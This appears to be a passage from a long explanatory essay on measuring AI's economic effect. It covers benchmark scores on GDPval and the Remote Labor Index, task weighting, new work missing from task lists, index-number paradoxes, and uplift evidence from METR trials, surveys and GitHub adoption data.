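Claude Opus 4.1 scored highest when GDPval appeared, with 47.6%. OpenAI's models had risen from 12.5% for GPT-4o to 39% for GPT-5. OpenAI reported no GDPval result for its later model GPT-6 Astra (EconoTimes, 2026). Patwardhan and colleagues had suggested that once AI caught up, the human work used for comparison could be replaced with the work of increasingly strong models. This would keep the test usable, but the baseline would move and the test would no longer compare AI with people.

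On APEX-Agents the first top score was 24.0%, by Gemini 3 Flash in January 2026.

The first agent to lead the RLI, Manus, scored 2.5%. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reported that by July 2026 Claude Fable 5 had reached 16.1%, Opus 4.8 8.3% and GPT-5.5 6.3%. Scale Labs later listed Opus 5.5 at 21.25% and GPT-6 Astra at 20.83%. *The Looming Labor Cliff* (Hinchcliffe, 2026) reported that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3% in November. The best score had risen about sixteenfold in just over a year.

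Some of that rise came from better working conditions. In 2025, sessions in the computer-use setup lasted an hour by default, and no run cost more than $30. By July 2026, 新智元 reports, agents had 24 hours, a powerful graphics processor and $50 per project, or $150 for Fable 5 because it charges more per word. A second agent played a demanding client and sent work back for correction. Fable 5 attempted only 218 of the 240 projects because US export controls interrupted the evaluation. It would have scored 14.6% if it had failed the other 22. Because working conditions changed while the projects stayed the same, the scores reflect progress both in models and in how people use them.

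Stricter grading probably doesn't explain the gap between GDPval and the RLI. The RLI's rule should, if anything, favor good work more, since a model as good as the human professional would score about 50% on GDPval and much higher on the RLI. Noisy grading may explain part of the gap, because graders who often disagree will sometimes prefer the weaker piece, which helps weak models on GDPval. But this noise is unlikely to raise a score from 1.7% to 39%.

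The tasks are a better explanation. GDPval has many reports, spreadsheets and slides. The RLI excludes most writing and has many projects in video, 3D design and architecture, where agents in 2025 could not check their own results. Graders found poor quality in 46% of deliverables, missing parts in 36% and corrupted files in 18%. Failures included videos that ran for eight seconds instead of eight minutes.

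RLI projects also take longer than GDPval tasks, and models did worse on the longer GDPval tasks. But 新智元 reports that on the RLI, the time a project took humans did not predict how hard it was for AI. The kind of work therefore probably matters more than its length.

### Equal, hours and wage weights

Suppose that each week a company buys 60 hours of customer support at $20 an hour, 20 hours of software development at $60 and 20 hours of legal work at $180. It tests two AI systems on tasks from each kind of work.

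| Work | Hours | Total pay | System A passes | System B passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer support | 60 | $1,200 | 90% | 40% |
| Software development | 20 | $1,200 | 50% | 50% |
| Legal work | 20 | $3,600 | 10% | 50% |
| **Equal weights** | | | **50%** | **47%** |
| **Hours weights** | | | **66%** | **44%** |
| **Wage weights** | | | **34%** | **48%** |

When tasks are weighted by hours, system A scores 0.6 × 90 + 0.2 × 50 + 0.2 × 10 = 66. Weighting by wages changes the weights to 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6, and its score falls to 34. System B moves from behind system A to ahead of it, although neither system's abilities have changed.

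Weighting tasks by hours suits an estimate of how much of people's time AI could take over, and weighting them by wages suits an estimate of how much of the wage bill it could take over. Equal weights suit neither estimate, but they are reasonable when nobody knows the true weights or when the aim is to see how widely a system's abilities extend.

GDPval has the same number of tasks for every occupation, so its overall score weights occupations equally. Concierges, who earn $1.8 billion a year in total, count as much as general and operations managers, who earn $477 billion. Patwardhan and colleagues used wages to choose the occupations but not to weight them.

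Mazeika and colleagues published their results with two sets of weights. Manus completed 2.5% of projects when each project counted equally. When projects were weighted by what the freelancers charged, its score fell to 1.2% ($1,720 out of $143,991), because it had succeeded on the cheaper ones. Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each completed 2.1% of projects, but Sonnet's were worth $1,280 and Grok's $858.

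They also calculate a price index, which they call "autoflation". It measures how much the cost of the whole bundle falls if a buyer uses AI for every project it can complete more cheaply than a person:

Autoflation = 1 − Σ(cheapest acceptable cost) / Σ(human cost)

This is 1 minus a Laspeyres index, since the bundle of projects never changes. AI attempts cost $2.34 on average, so Manus's successes alone would have lowered the price of the bundle by about 1.2%.

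Accounting for cost can change a result much more than weighting the tasks does. Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026) estimates that robots can perform three-quarters of physical tasks in the United States, though mostly in limited settings. Those tasks take up 34% of all working hours, but robots are cheap enough to compete with people on only 0.3% of job tasks.

### From tasks to a whole job

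Most AI tests consist of narrow tasks such as fixing a bug or writing a report, and it is uncertain whether success on them carries over to messy, open-ended jobs. This is the first question in *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI. The group's polling found that people who use AI at work still mostly use it for only part of a task. Epoch AI considers the RLI a step beyond narrow tasks, and it considers a café owned and run by an AI agent a bigger step.

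Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, give three reasons why test scores suggest a larger economic effect than AI has had. Test makers often design tests to separate new models from old ones rather than to compare models with people, they prefer tasks that are easy to grade, and developers sometimes train models for the test. Hong and colleagues therefore tested AI on their own regular work, such as graphic design and planning research, and judged it by the standards they apply to colleagues. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra averaged 65% on the paper's marking scheme, which, as with the checklist example above, does not mean they finished 65% of the tasks.

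GDPval's tasks do not require communication with other people, and the prompts supply the full context. Graders thought 89% of the requests were about as clear as real ones. But GPT-5 did worse when Patwardhan and colleagues cut the prompts to 42% of their length, leaving out where to find data and how to approach the problem. It struggled to work out the missing context.

Somebody also has to check the AI's work. GPT-5 finished GDPval tasks 90 times as fast as the professionals, who took 404 minutes on average. But if a professional spends 109 minutes reviewing each answer and redoes the 61% that fall short, the work goes only 1.12 times as fast as it would without AI. With GPT-4o, the same process would be slower than working without AI. Better models save much more time because there is less to redo, but people still have to review the output until they trust it enough to stop.

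Greg Burnham, who leads Epoch AI's work on benchmarks, defends narrow tests. On Epoch AI's podcast, his colleague Anson Ho pointed out that a model can answer the difficult science questions in GPQA and still be unable to do a scientist's job. Burnham replied that such a model can at least answer other questions of that kind. He thinks people now learn a smaller share of what they want to know about AI from tests, but more in total because AI can do more. He also thinks that even a test on which AI gets full marks on the day of release helps put numbers on an impression of rapid progress.

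Burnham's point holds for the tasks in the test and others like them. It does not show what percentage of a job an AI can do, because that also depends on how the tasks fit together and who decides what to do next. Low scores are easier to interpret than high ones, provided the testers gave the AI good tools and enough time. An AI that cannot produce a spreadsheet from clear specifications cannot replace an analyst who also has to work out which spreadsheet the client needs.

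## Work that did not exist when the list was made

The professionals who wrote GDPval's tasks and the freelancers who sold projects to the RLI supplied work they had already done. Every task list made this way leaves out work that appears later, which is another form of the new-goods problem. How much this omission matters depends on how quickly new work appears and how quickly AI can learn it.

### How much of today's work is new

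The US Census Bureau keeps an index of about 35,000 job titles to classify people's written descriptions of their jobs. When staff repeatedly find a title that fits nothing in the index, managers decide whether it is distinct and common enough to add. Autor, Chin and colleagues (2024), in *New Frontiers*, compared successive editions of this index and discarded rewordings, such as "Software applications developer" when "Software developer" was already there. They estimate that about 60% of Americans employed in 2018 worked under titles added since 1940. The share was 74% among professionals and 46% among production workers.

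The Bureau publishes how many people work in each broader occupation, but not how many hold each title. Autor and colleagues therefore assumed that if 10 of an occupation's 200 titles are new, 5% of its workers do new work. But a new title probably has few holders at first. In *What Makes New Work Different from More Work?* (Autor, Chin and colleagues, 2026), the same team used confidential survey records to match each worker's own description to the closest title. They found that 18.3% of workers in 2011–2023 had titles introduced since 1970, whereas the older method gives about a third.

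If the older method overstates new work since 1940 by the same factor, the 60% becomes about 33%. The error is probably smaller, because workers have had decades to enter the older titles. The direct count may also be slightly low, since it treats doubtful matches as old work and the Bureau last updated the index in 2018. Averaged over the period, 18.3% is about 0.4 percentage points a year, so a task basket would miss roughly 4% of employment after ten years.

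A new title does not always mean a new task, though. "Sommelier" entered the index in 2010, long after people began recommending wine in restaurants, and a list from 1940 could have included that task. Tasks can also change under an old title, as when secretaries began using spreadsheets and email. The Bureau does not systematically remove titles that have died out, so the index shows new work arriving but not old work disappearing.

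Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, explain why new work matters for wages. Automation moves tasks from people to machines and reduces the share of income that goes to workers. New tasks in which people have a comparative advantage raise that share again, and they call this the reinstatement effect. They conclude from industry data that, over the previous three decades, automation had displaced workers faster and the reinstatement effect had weakened.

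Evidence from patents suggests that automation itself does not produce the new work. Autor and colleagues compared the text of American patents with descriptions of each occupation's output and its workers' tasks. Inventions that improved or extended an occupation's output, as solar cells did for electricians, predicted new job titles, while inventions that took over workers' tasks did not.

### Why growth can slow when people get something new

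Philip Trammell, an economist at Epoch AI, has shown that new goods can cause trouble even for an index that updates its weights continuously. His starting point in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths* (2026) is the usual definition of real growth as an average of how fast the quantity of each good grows, weighted by spending:

g = Σσᵢgᵢ

Here gᵢ is the growth rate of good i and σᵢ is its current share of spending. If a good accounts for 20% of spending, producing 1% more of it adds 0.2% to the total.

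Suppose an economy produces only food, and output rises 5% a year, so real growth is 5%. Then someone invents the string quartet. Once the number of performances is more than negligible, it grows by 1% a year. People can enjoy only so much food, so as food becomes abundant, its price collapses and they spend a growing share of their money on quartets. When quartets take half of spending, real growth is 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 1 = 3%. At 90% of spending it is 1.4%, and it keeps falling towards 1%. Yet people have as much food as they would have had without quartets, and they also have music.

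If the quartets then disappear, their quantity falls to zero, which can only reduce real GDP further. People have the same food as if nobody had ever invented quartets, but real GDP is lower because food's growth counted for less while people were spending on music. If quartets took half of spending for ten years, the economy would grow by 34% instead of 63%, and removing them would not make up the difference. Real GDP therefore depends on which goods arrived along the way and in what order.

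Order would not matter if everyone had the same tastes and, as they got richer, bought more of everything in the same proportions. Diewert called this assumption useful but unsupported by the data. Without it, order matters even with better price statistics.

An earlier post, *The ambiguous effect of full automation + new goods on GDP growth* (trammell, 2025), applies the idea to AI. In its example, production of the only good grows by 2% a year until a breakthrough automates everything and makes a second good possible. Productivity then grows by 30% a year for 14 years. After that, productivity in the first good doubles every year while productivity in the second stops improving. By then the first good accounts for only 1/67 of spending, so GDP grows by 1.5% a year (100%/67), slower than before automation. Without the second good, GDP would grow by 100% a year.

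In a comment on that post, Jess Riedel objected that this is basically Baumol's cost disease, in which slow-growing goods hold back overall growth. Riedel made both goods available from the start and got the same kind of slowdown. Trammell agrees that the two are closely related but points out that new goods can slow growth even if the production of every existing good explodes. Even a task list that includes all of today's slow-growing work will therefore miss work that nobody has thought of yet.

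Going back to fixed weights does not solve the problem either. Riedel notes that a transistor cost about $1,000 in 1949 and that factories now make nearly 10²¹ a year. At 1949 prices, one year's transistors alone would be worth nearly 10²⁴ dollars, billions of times the world's actual GDP. In a similar example from Trammell, someone turns the oceans into orange juice. Output measured at old prices would soar, but most of life would go on as before.

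Growth could still be fast. If machines do everything, Trammell's middle range for the peak growth rate runs from ten to a trillion times today's rate. But he argues that the growth rate is a poor guide to how much has changed. In *When GDP Misleads* (2026), Trammell and Charles Jones try to infer living standards from the value of a statistical life, which measures what people will pay to reduce their risk of dying. Their results suggest that lifetime well-being in the United States may have risen more than fivefold since 1940, while conventional calculations show that it roughly doubled. But if the correct interest rate is four percentage points higher than the one they used, the same method shows a fall of more than half, so it is not yet a dependable replacement.

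### The same problem in a measure of automation

The following example is an inference from Trammell's argument, which is about GDP. Suppose the staff at each of two companies spend 100 hours a week on the same work. AI halves the time this work takes, and each company also hires people for 100 hours a week of a new kind of work that AI cannot speed up. The companies differ only in which change comes first. A chained index, which tracks how much human time a given amount of work needs, stays the same when the new work arrives because there is no earlier figure for that work.

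| Order of events | Weekly hours | First link | Second link | Chained index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI, then new work | 100 → 50 → 150 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| New work, then AI | 100 → 200 → 150 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

Both companies end up doing the same work with the same AI in the same 150 hours, but the first would report that AI has cut the human time needed by 50% and the second by 25%. The Laspeyres, Paasche and Fisher formulas all give the same result here, because the amount of each kind of work stays the same once a company has started doing it. If the second company later dropped the new work, its index would still be 0.75, even though it would be doing its original work in half the original time.

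A chained measure could also fail to show that AI was speeding up. In another of Trammell's models, each good in turn becomes free and unlimited, but by then people have moved their spending to newer goods that are still scarce, so the overall growth rate never changes. Similarly, people might keep moving to work that AI had not yet learned. A measure weighted by the hours people currently work might then show steady progress even if AI mastered each kind of work at an explosive rate.

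### How long new work stays human

As with Togelius's argument, how long people keep doing new work depends on how fast AI learns to do it. Between 1920 and 1940, AT&T installed mechanical telephone switches city by city, and Autor and colleagues recount that the number of local operators fell by 50 to 80% within a decade of each switchover. The switches could not do the jobs the operators took next, but AI might, after a delay, learn to do the new jobs of the workers it displaces.

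We can use the census figures to estimate roughly how much work this delay would protect. Suppose AI can do all older work, and new work keeps appearing at 0.4% of employment a year. If AI needs ten years to learn each new kind, about 4% of employment at any time is work it can't yet do. If it needs one year, the figure is 0.4%. AI might also help people invent new work faster, and if new work appeared ten times as fast, a one-year delay would again protect about 4%. So a high rate of invention protects people only if AI learns the new work slowly enough.

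New skills do not stay scarce for long, even among people. According to Autor and colleagues, people with job titles introduced in 2000–2018 earned about 4.7% more than similar workers in older jobs. The premium was about 1.6% for titles from 1980–1999 and had disappeared for those from the 1970s. The data cannot show whether it shrank because more people learned the skills or because demand fell. If learning is the main reason, a fast-learning AI would probably make the premium disappear sooner.

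The faster AI learns new tasks, the weaker the case for constantly revising a task list to keep up with new work. If AI learns them almost at once, a list several years old would still measure its ability almost accurately. But a slow learner falls furthest behind people on the newest tasks, so leaving those tasks out overstates what it can do.

### When the automated share and the economic effect diverge

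Even with a complete and current list, the share of tasks AI has taken over may not indicate how much the economy has changed. Restrepo, whose model of the economy after AGI allows people to keep some work that computers could do, divides work into two kinds:

- *Bottleneck work* limits growth. Output cannot grow indefinitely unless the amount of this work also grows indefinitely, or an extra unit of it becomes infinitely valuable. His examples include producing food and energy, advancing science and keeping order.
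- *Supplementary work* does not limit growth. Output can grow indefinitely while the amount of this work stays the same and the value of an extra unit stays limited. Arts and crafts, hospitality, design and customer support may be examples.

In Restrepo's model, AI eventually does every kind of bottleneck work, because the economy has to expand all bottleneck work together as computing power grows, and the supply of people is limited. AI may leave some supplementary work entirely to people, since computing power is more useful elsewhere. Nobody can earn more than it would cost to do their work by computer, so total wages stop growing while output continues to grow.

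Suppose AI takes over 60% of tasks and never does the rest, and total wages stay at $50 trillion. As output grows from $100 trillion to $1,000 trillion, workers' share of income falls from 50% to 5%, while the automated share of tasks remains 60%.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, describe the opposite case, in which machines do most tasks and output hardly changes. They treat tasks as "weak links", meaning that each is essential and having more of one is a poor substitute for another. How poor depends on the elasticity of substitution, which in their model is below 1. If it is 0.5, for example, the formula for output simplifies to

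output = 1 / Σ(wᵢ/yᵢ)

where wᵢ is the weight of task i, the weights add up to 1, and yᵢ is how much of the task gets done compared with the start. If machines do an unlimited amount of half the tasks and people do the same amount of the other half as before, output only doubles. At 90% of tasks it rises tenfold. Moving workers to the remaining tasks would raise output further, but it would still be limited until machines could do everything.

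Jones and Tonetti estimate that if American businesses had automated no tasks after 1950, they would have had essentially no productivity growth up to 2023. In their simulation of future growth, growth accelerates for at least 75 years, but output is only 4% higher in 2040 and 19% higher in 2060 than it would be without the acceleration. The path for those 75 years is much the same whether machines eventually take over every task or people keep a few forever.

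The weak-link argument is stronger than these numbers. Jones and Tonetti call the numbers very preliminary because they asked ChatGPT to estimate what fraction of tasks each industry had automated. They also calibrated the simulation to the history of machines that could not learn new jobs. If AI takes over the remaining tasks much faster than they did, the weak links will hold back output for a much shorter time.

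### What to do with new tasks

A measure can ignore new tasks. Both companies in the example above would then report that AI has halved the human time needed for their original work, whichever change came first, and the result would stay comparable from year to year. But the measure would leave out the new work, which now takes up two-thirds of their staff's time.

Adding new tasks at a later revision keeps the list closer to current work, but the result may then depend on whether AI learns a task before or after it joins the list. If AI learned a new task within two years and the list added it after ten, the measure would never record that progress. The late addition of mobile phones to the CPI hid their falling prices in the same way. The delay can be long. "Artificial intelligence specialist" entered the census index only in 2000, although people had been doing the job for decades.

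Some new tasks no longer count as new if the list describes tasks broadly enough. Jones and Tonetti keep a fixed set of tasks and treat anything new as a better way of doing one of them. Farmers have always tilled the soil, first by hand, then with an ox and a plough, and now with a tractor guided by GPS. Jones and Tonetti fix the set partly for convenience, since adding a task could reduce output in a model where every task is essential. Broad descriptions don't solve the problem for a test, because testers who keep "till the soil" on the list still have to choose a particular field and tools, and these will come from a particular year.

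Reporting the old and new baskets side by side is the best of these options for understanding what has changed. Each company would publish a 50% saving on its original work and a 25% saving on all its present work. Reporting both baskets also helps when a definition of AGI changes. However, this approach costs more, because testers have to keep the old tasks, software and graders available. It also lets people quote whichever figure suits them, and it does not provide the single number that a law or contract may need.

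Even two baskets drawn from records of human jobs leave out work that machines have done from the start. Autor and colleagues think it quite plausible that automation creates such tasks, but they could not measure them because no person ever held the job, so no job title entered the index. Some of this work is work nobody would have paid a person to do, and finding it requires records of what people use AI for.

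## Measuring AI's help when people change what they do

People who get AI tools soon start doing work they would never have done by hand. An analyst who used to make two charts a week may make thirty once each takes only a minute. AI saves the analyst a little time if we count only the original two charts, but days if we count all thirty. Researchers use the term *uplift* for the factor by which access to AI raises a person's speed or the value of what they produce. Measuring it requires choosing between the tasks people used to do and the tasks they do now. This is the choice between a Laspeyres and a Paasche index, with hours in place of prices.

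### Three measures of uplift

In its post *Task Substitution and Uplift*, METR distinguishes three measures:

- *Uplift on old tasks* is how many times faster people could do their pre-AI work if they had AI.
- *Uplift in value* is how many times more value they produce in the same hours, once they have rearranged their work to suit AI.
- *Uplift on new tasks* is how many times longer their present work would take without AI.

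Cunningham and Whitfill (2026), in *Formal Uplift*, provide the mathematics. Let t₁ and t₂ be the hours a task takes without and with AI, x₁ and x₂ how often a person does it before and after getting AI, and u the value of everything they do. Then:

- Uplift on old tasks = Σt₁x₁ / Σt₂x₁
- Uplift in value = u(x₂) / u(x₁)
- Uplift on new tasks = Σt₁x₂ / Σt₂x₂

A Laspeyres index of task times is Σt₂x₁ / Σt₁x₁, so the uplift on old tasks is 1 divided by that index. The uplift on new tasks is likewise 1 divided by the Paasche index.

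In METR's examples, a software engineer spends eight hours a day writing documents and pull requests (proposed code changes). AI speeds up only the pull requests. The value of a day's work is √(documents × pull requests), so the engineer does best by spending half the day on each.

| | Pull requests twice as fast | Pull requests five times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| Hours per document | 1 | 1 |
| Hours per pull request | 1, then 0.5 | 5, then 1 |
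| A day's work before AI | 4 documents, 4 pull requests | 4 documents, 0.8 pull requests |
| A day's work with AI | 4 documents, 8 pull requests | 4 documents, 4 pull requests |
| **Uplift on old tasks** | 8 / 6 = 1.33 (**+33%**) | 8 / 4.8 = 1.67 (**+67%**) |
| **Uplift in value** | √32 / √16 = 1.41 (**+41%**) | √16 / √3.2 = 2.24 (**+124%**) |
| **Uplift on new tasks** | 12 / 8 = 1.50 (**+50%**) | 24 / 8 = 3.00 (**+200%**) |

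Estimates of AI's help based on the old and new tasks are similar when AI doubles the speed of pull requests, but very different when it makes them five times as fast. So which set of tasks we measure matters more as AI improves.

In both columns, the geometric mean of the two outer figures equals the uplift in value (√(1.33 × 1.50) = 1.41 and √(1.67 × 3.00) = 2.24). This is the Fisher formula again, and it is exact here only because the engineer splits the day equally. If value were instead documents^¼ × pull requests^¾, pull requests would take three-quarters of the day, and a fivefold speed-up would give 2.50 on old tasks and 4.00 on new ones. The geometric mean of these is 3.16, below the uplift in value of 3.34. If pull requests took only a quarter of the day, the geometric mean would be 1.58, above the uplift of 1.50.

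### Why value uplift lies between the other two

The first example, where the uplift on old tasks is 1.33, illustrates the proof. With AI, the old tasks would take six hours, so in an eight-hour day the engineer could do 1.33 times as much of each and produce 1.33 times the old value. A sensible engineer switches to a different mix only if it is worth at least as much, so the uplift in value is at least 1.33.

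Now take the new tasks, which would need 12 hours without AI. Before AI, the engineer could have done two-thirds as much of each in eight hours and produced two-thirds of the new value. The engineer chose the old mix, so the old mix was worth at least that much, and the new value is at most 1.5 times the old. The same reasoning works for any number of tasks and any speed-ups:

uplift on old tasks ≤ uplift in value ≤ uplift on new tasks

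This assumes that doing 1.33 times as much of everything produces 1.33 times the value, which is doubtful for something like a weekly report. Without that assumption, the lower limit applies to the time AI saves in producing the old value, and the upper limit to the time it saves in producing the new value. The two limits in Konüs's result for the cost of living also apply to different quantities.

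The proof also assumes that people spend their time in the most valuable way and know how much AI speeds up each task. If they misjudge the speedup, the order can reverse. Suppose the engineer believes AI speeds up pull requests and so goes from spending four hours a day on them to six, but each one actually takes 1.25 hours with AI instead of 1. The uplift is 0.89 on the old tasks (8/9) and 0.85 on the new ones (6.8/8). METR adds that people may use AI on a task to learn, and that there is no standard way to divide work into tasks.

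### Cadillac tasks

The gap is widest when AI makes it practical to do work that people would not have considered before. Cunningham (2026), in *LLM Time-Saving and Demand Theory*, compares this to selling a Cadillac for the price of a Toyota. Someone who was content with a Toyota gets a better car, but the gain is smaller than the difference between the two cars' original prices. METR calls work that people do only because AI has made it quick a *Cadillac task*.

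In one of METR's examples, an academic spends a tenth of the working week on a small website that would have taken 30 times as long without AI. In a 40-hour week, that is four hours instead of 120. If AI does nothing for the other 36 hours, the uplift on new tasks is (36 + 120) / 40 = 3.9. The website is presumably worth at least the four hours of other work the academic gave up for it, but less than 120 hours of other work, since nobody spent that long on it before. The uplift in value could therefore be anywhere between 1 and 3.9, and timing the work more precisely would not narrow the range.

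*Formal Uplift* describes how one of its two authors began building personal apps with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, once the model Opus 4.5 could produce a working app from a single request. Work that would have taken him months now took minutes. Earlier tools had also reduced the time needed, but not enough to make him start. Cunningham and Whitfill take this as evidence that the apps were worth little compared with the effort, and consider the gain in value modest. They suspect such tasks are common, which would help explain why workers report feeling two to ten times as productive while economic growth remains modest.

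A demand curve, which here plots how often someone does a task against the time it takes, shows where the error comes from. When that time falls, the gain in value is the area under the curve between the old time and the new one. The old-task measure multiplies the full reduction in time by the old frequency, which underestimates the gain, and the new-task measure multiplies it by the new frequency, which overestimates the gain. People almost never do a Cadillac task until it takes very little time, so the new-task measure can exaggerate the gain without limit.

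But not everything people start doing with AI is trivial. If nobody could do a task without AI, the uplift on new tasks would be infinite, whether the task was curing a disease or writing a joke.

### From Claude conversations to the whole economy

In *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations*, published by Anthropic, Tamkin and McCrory (2025) used chats to estimate AI's effect on the American economy. They had Claude read 100,000 conversations and estimate how long each task would have taken a professional without AI, and how long it took the user with AI. On these estimates, the average task would have taken 1.4 hours without AI, and AI reduced the time by 80%. They matched the conversations to tasks in O*NET and weighted each task by its share of the national wage bill. Claude also estimated how long workers spend on each task, which O*NET does not record. They assumed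 that AI did not speed up tasks that were missing from the conversations.

METR summarises the result as a 17% rise in productivity. People regularly use Claude for about 11% of wage-weighted tasks, and a time saving of 80% makes a task five times as fast, so the rise is 0.11 × ln 5, or roughly 17%. Tamkin and McCrory report 1.8 percentage points of extra growth a year for ten years, assuming that the whole economy adopts 2025's models by the end of the decade and that the models never improve.

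The logarithm comes from Hulten's theorem, a standard way of adding up small productivity gains. For a gain as large as fivefold, it is right only if people go on spending the same share of their time on the faster tasks. Cunningham gives a more general formula. If AI makes tasks that took a share s of the time β times as fast, and ε is the elasticity of substitution between those tasks and the rest, output is multiplied by

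((1 − s) + sβ^(ε−1))^(1/(ε−1))

The table applies it to a fivefold speed-up on 10% of a person's time.

| How people respond | Gain if 10% is the share before AI | Gain if 10% is the share with AI |
|---|---|---|
| They need all tasks in fixed proportions (ε = 0) | 8.7% | 40.0% |
| They keep the same time shares (ε = 1) | 17.5% | 17.5% |
| They move towards the faster tasks (ε = 2) | 40.0% | 8.7% |

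The 17% estimate uses O*NET weights from before AI, so the left-hand column applies to it. The estimate is too low if people shift towards the tasks AI speeds up, and too high if they need all tasks in fixed proportions.

METR thinks the estimate is probably too high for another reason. An O*NET task is a group of tasks, such as everything a translator does to "rewrite material into specified languages". Claude may make translating the paragraphs people give it five times as fast, but people tend to give it the paragraphs it handles well. If only a fifth of the old work in each group became five times as fast, the same calculation would give 0.11 × 0.2 × ln 5, or 3.5%.

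Other errors bias the estimates in both directions. The conversations don't show the time users spend checking or correcting answers, and they leave out every AI tool except Claude's chat service. Tamkin and McCrory tested Claude's time estimates on 1,000 software tasks. The estimates had a correlation of 0.44 with the actual times, compared with 0.50 for the developers' own estimates. That is a respectable result, but it shows how well Claude ranks tasks by length, not how much time AI saves on them.

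### Trials in which developers work without AI

A randomised trial can measure how long work takes without AI, so researchers don't have to estimate it. In METR's first trial, which ran from February to June 2025, 16 experienced open-source developers listed 246 tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly selected the tasks on which they could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%, although the developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster. The tools and the developers' experience with them have changed a great deal since then.

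METR began a second trial in August 2025, with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. They worked on more than 800 tasks across 143 projects. METR reported in February 2026 that tasks took the original developers 18% less time with AI (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more) and the new developers 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). Neither result rules out that AI made no difference.

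METR does not trust these figures, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided any task that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it, and another finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. METR had also reduced the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people less willing to work without AI.

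Withholding tasks can hide a large effect. Suppose developers submit tasks that make up 70% of their work, on which AI saves 4% of the time, and withhold the other 30%, on which it would save half. The trial would measure a saving of 4%, but AI would save about 18% across all their work. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) found a similar pattern among the tasks developers did submit. AI saved 6% of the time overall but 12% on tasks developers had expected it to shorten substantially. METR concludes that its figures are probably too low and that developers were probably faster with AI in early 2026 than a year before, but that the trial provides very little evidence of how much faster.

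It is also unclear which basket of tasks such a trial measures. Developers who know that AI will be randomly disallowed on half their tasks will choose a list somewhere between what they would do without AI and what they would do with it. METR makes this point about both trials, although the developers in the first do not seem to have changed their tasks much. In the second, some said they now chose different kinds of work with AI, or wrote more tests and documentation for the same task.

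### Transcripts and surveys

Collecting records of people using AI is much cheaper than running trials. In a study by Amy Deng, METR collected 5,305 Claude Code transcripts that seven of its technical staff had produced in January 2026. An AI judge estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed for the successful parts of each transcript. Deng measured the time with AI by counting every ten-minute period in which the person typed at least one message. The ratio of the estimated time to the time with AI ranged from about 1.5 to 13 across the seven people. The person with the highest ratio usually had more than two agents working at once.

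This is an uplift on new tasks, and only on those for which people chose Claude Code. Deng treats it as a soft upper limit on how much more productive the staff had become. In a small check on one person's work, about 47% of the estimated unaided time was for tasks the person would not have done without AI. Time spent on other work also lowers the overall uplift. Someone who is four times as fast during four hours of coding, and then spends four hours in meetings, has an overall uplift of 2.5. The judge's estimates were also usually higher than people's. They were typically within a factor of two or three, but there were only 34 human estimates to compare.

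Epoch AI applied a similar method to 41 core contributors to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, whose code is public. In the second quarter of 2026, they produced code that would have taken an engineer more than 24 hours without AI on 8% of their working days, up from 2% a year earlier. Epoch AI also treats this result as an upper limit on AI's help, because without AI the engineers would have built less or something different.

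Researchers can ask people about value directly. METR surveyed 349 engineers, researchers, academics and founders between February and April 2026. One question asked how long they would have needed, without AI, to deliver work as valuable as last month's. Across three questions of this kind, the median uplift in value was between 1.4 and 2. The median uplift in speed was 3. The theory predicts that the uplift in value will be smaller than the uplift in speed, as it was here. METR was surprised that the gap was not wider, since it had expected many cases like the academic's website.

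The gap is more informative than the levels. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and those who did may be unusually keen on AI. METR's own staff, who knew how badly developers had judged their speed in the 2025 trial, reported the smallest gains of any group. Seven people gave at least two answers of 10 or more. METR could inspect public work from two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain in value. METR suspects that people in Anthropic's internal surveys also answer about their new tasks, which would make their estimates too high.

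### From code to finished software

Researchers can count how much more people produce instead of asking them. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar one who had not. For the second developer, they used activity from exactly a year earlier, in case that person had since started using AI privately. The table shows the increase 21 to 30 weeks after adoption. A commit is a saved set of changes, and a release is a version published for others to use.

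| AI tool | Lines of code | Commits | Pull requests | Projects worked on | Releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autocomplete | +228% | +36% | +11% | +14% | +10% |
| Agents working alongside the developer | +741% | +109% | +65% | +26% | +20% |
| Agents working alone | +658% | +34% | +72% | +14% | none reported |

Adding up the effects of the three tools gives the headline figures of about 180% more commits, 50% more projects and 30% more releases. However, people often adopted agents when they were already using autocomplete, in which case it would be better to compound the effects, as a chained index does. That would raise the figure for commits to about 230% but hardly change the one for releases.

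People adopting tools when they are busy probably explains only part of the effects. Developers who took up Docker, a tool without AI, made 23% more commits in the long run, a much smaller increase than among those who took up agents. The estimate for releases is less certain than the others because it covers only the minority of developers who had published a release in the weeks before adoption.

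Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinking effects to weak links, the stages that still depend on people, such as review and testing. They estimate that the elasticity of substitution between the output of one stage and the human effort in the next is 0.25. Combined with their other estimates, this means even unlimited code would raise the next stage's output by only 59% if people put no more effort into that stage. But Cadillac tasks could produce a similar pattern, because commits will rise much faster than releases if developers use AI to write small tools they never meant to publish. Counts of commits and releases alone cannot distinguish the two explanations.

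More releases do not necessarily mean more value. The number of new iPhone apps rose from 30,000–50,000 a month before 2025 to about 100,000 by April 2026, but the total use of each month's new apps in their first three months did not increase. The share of apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from 79% to 86%. The extra apps may be poor, or people may not have found them yet.

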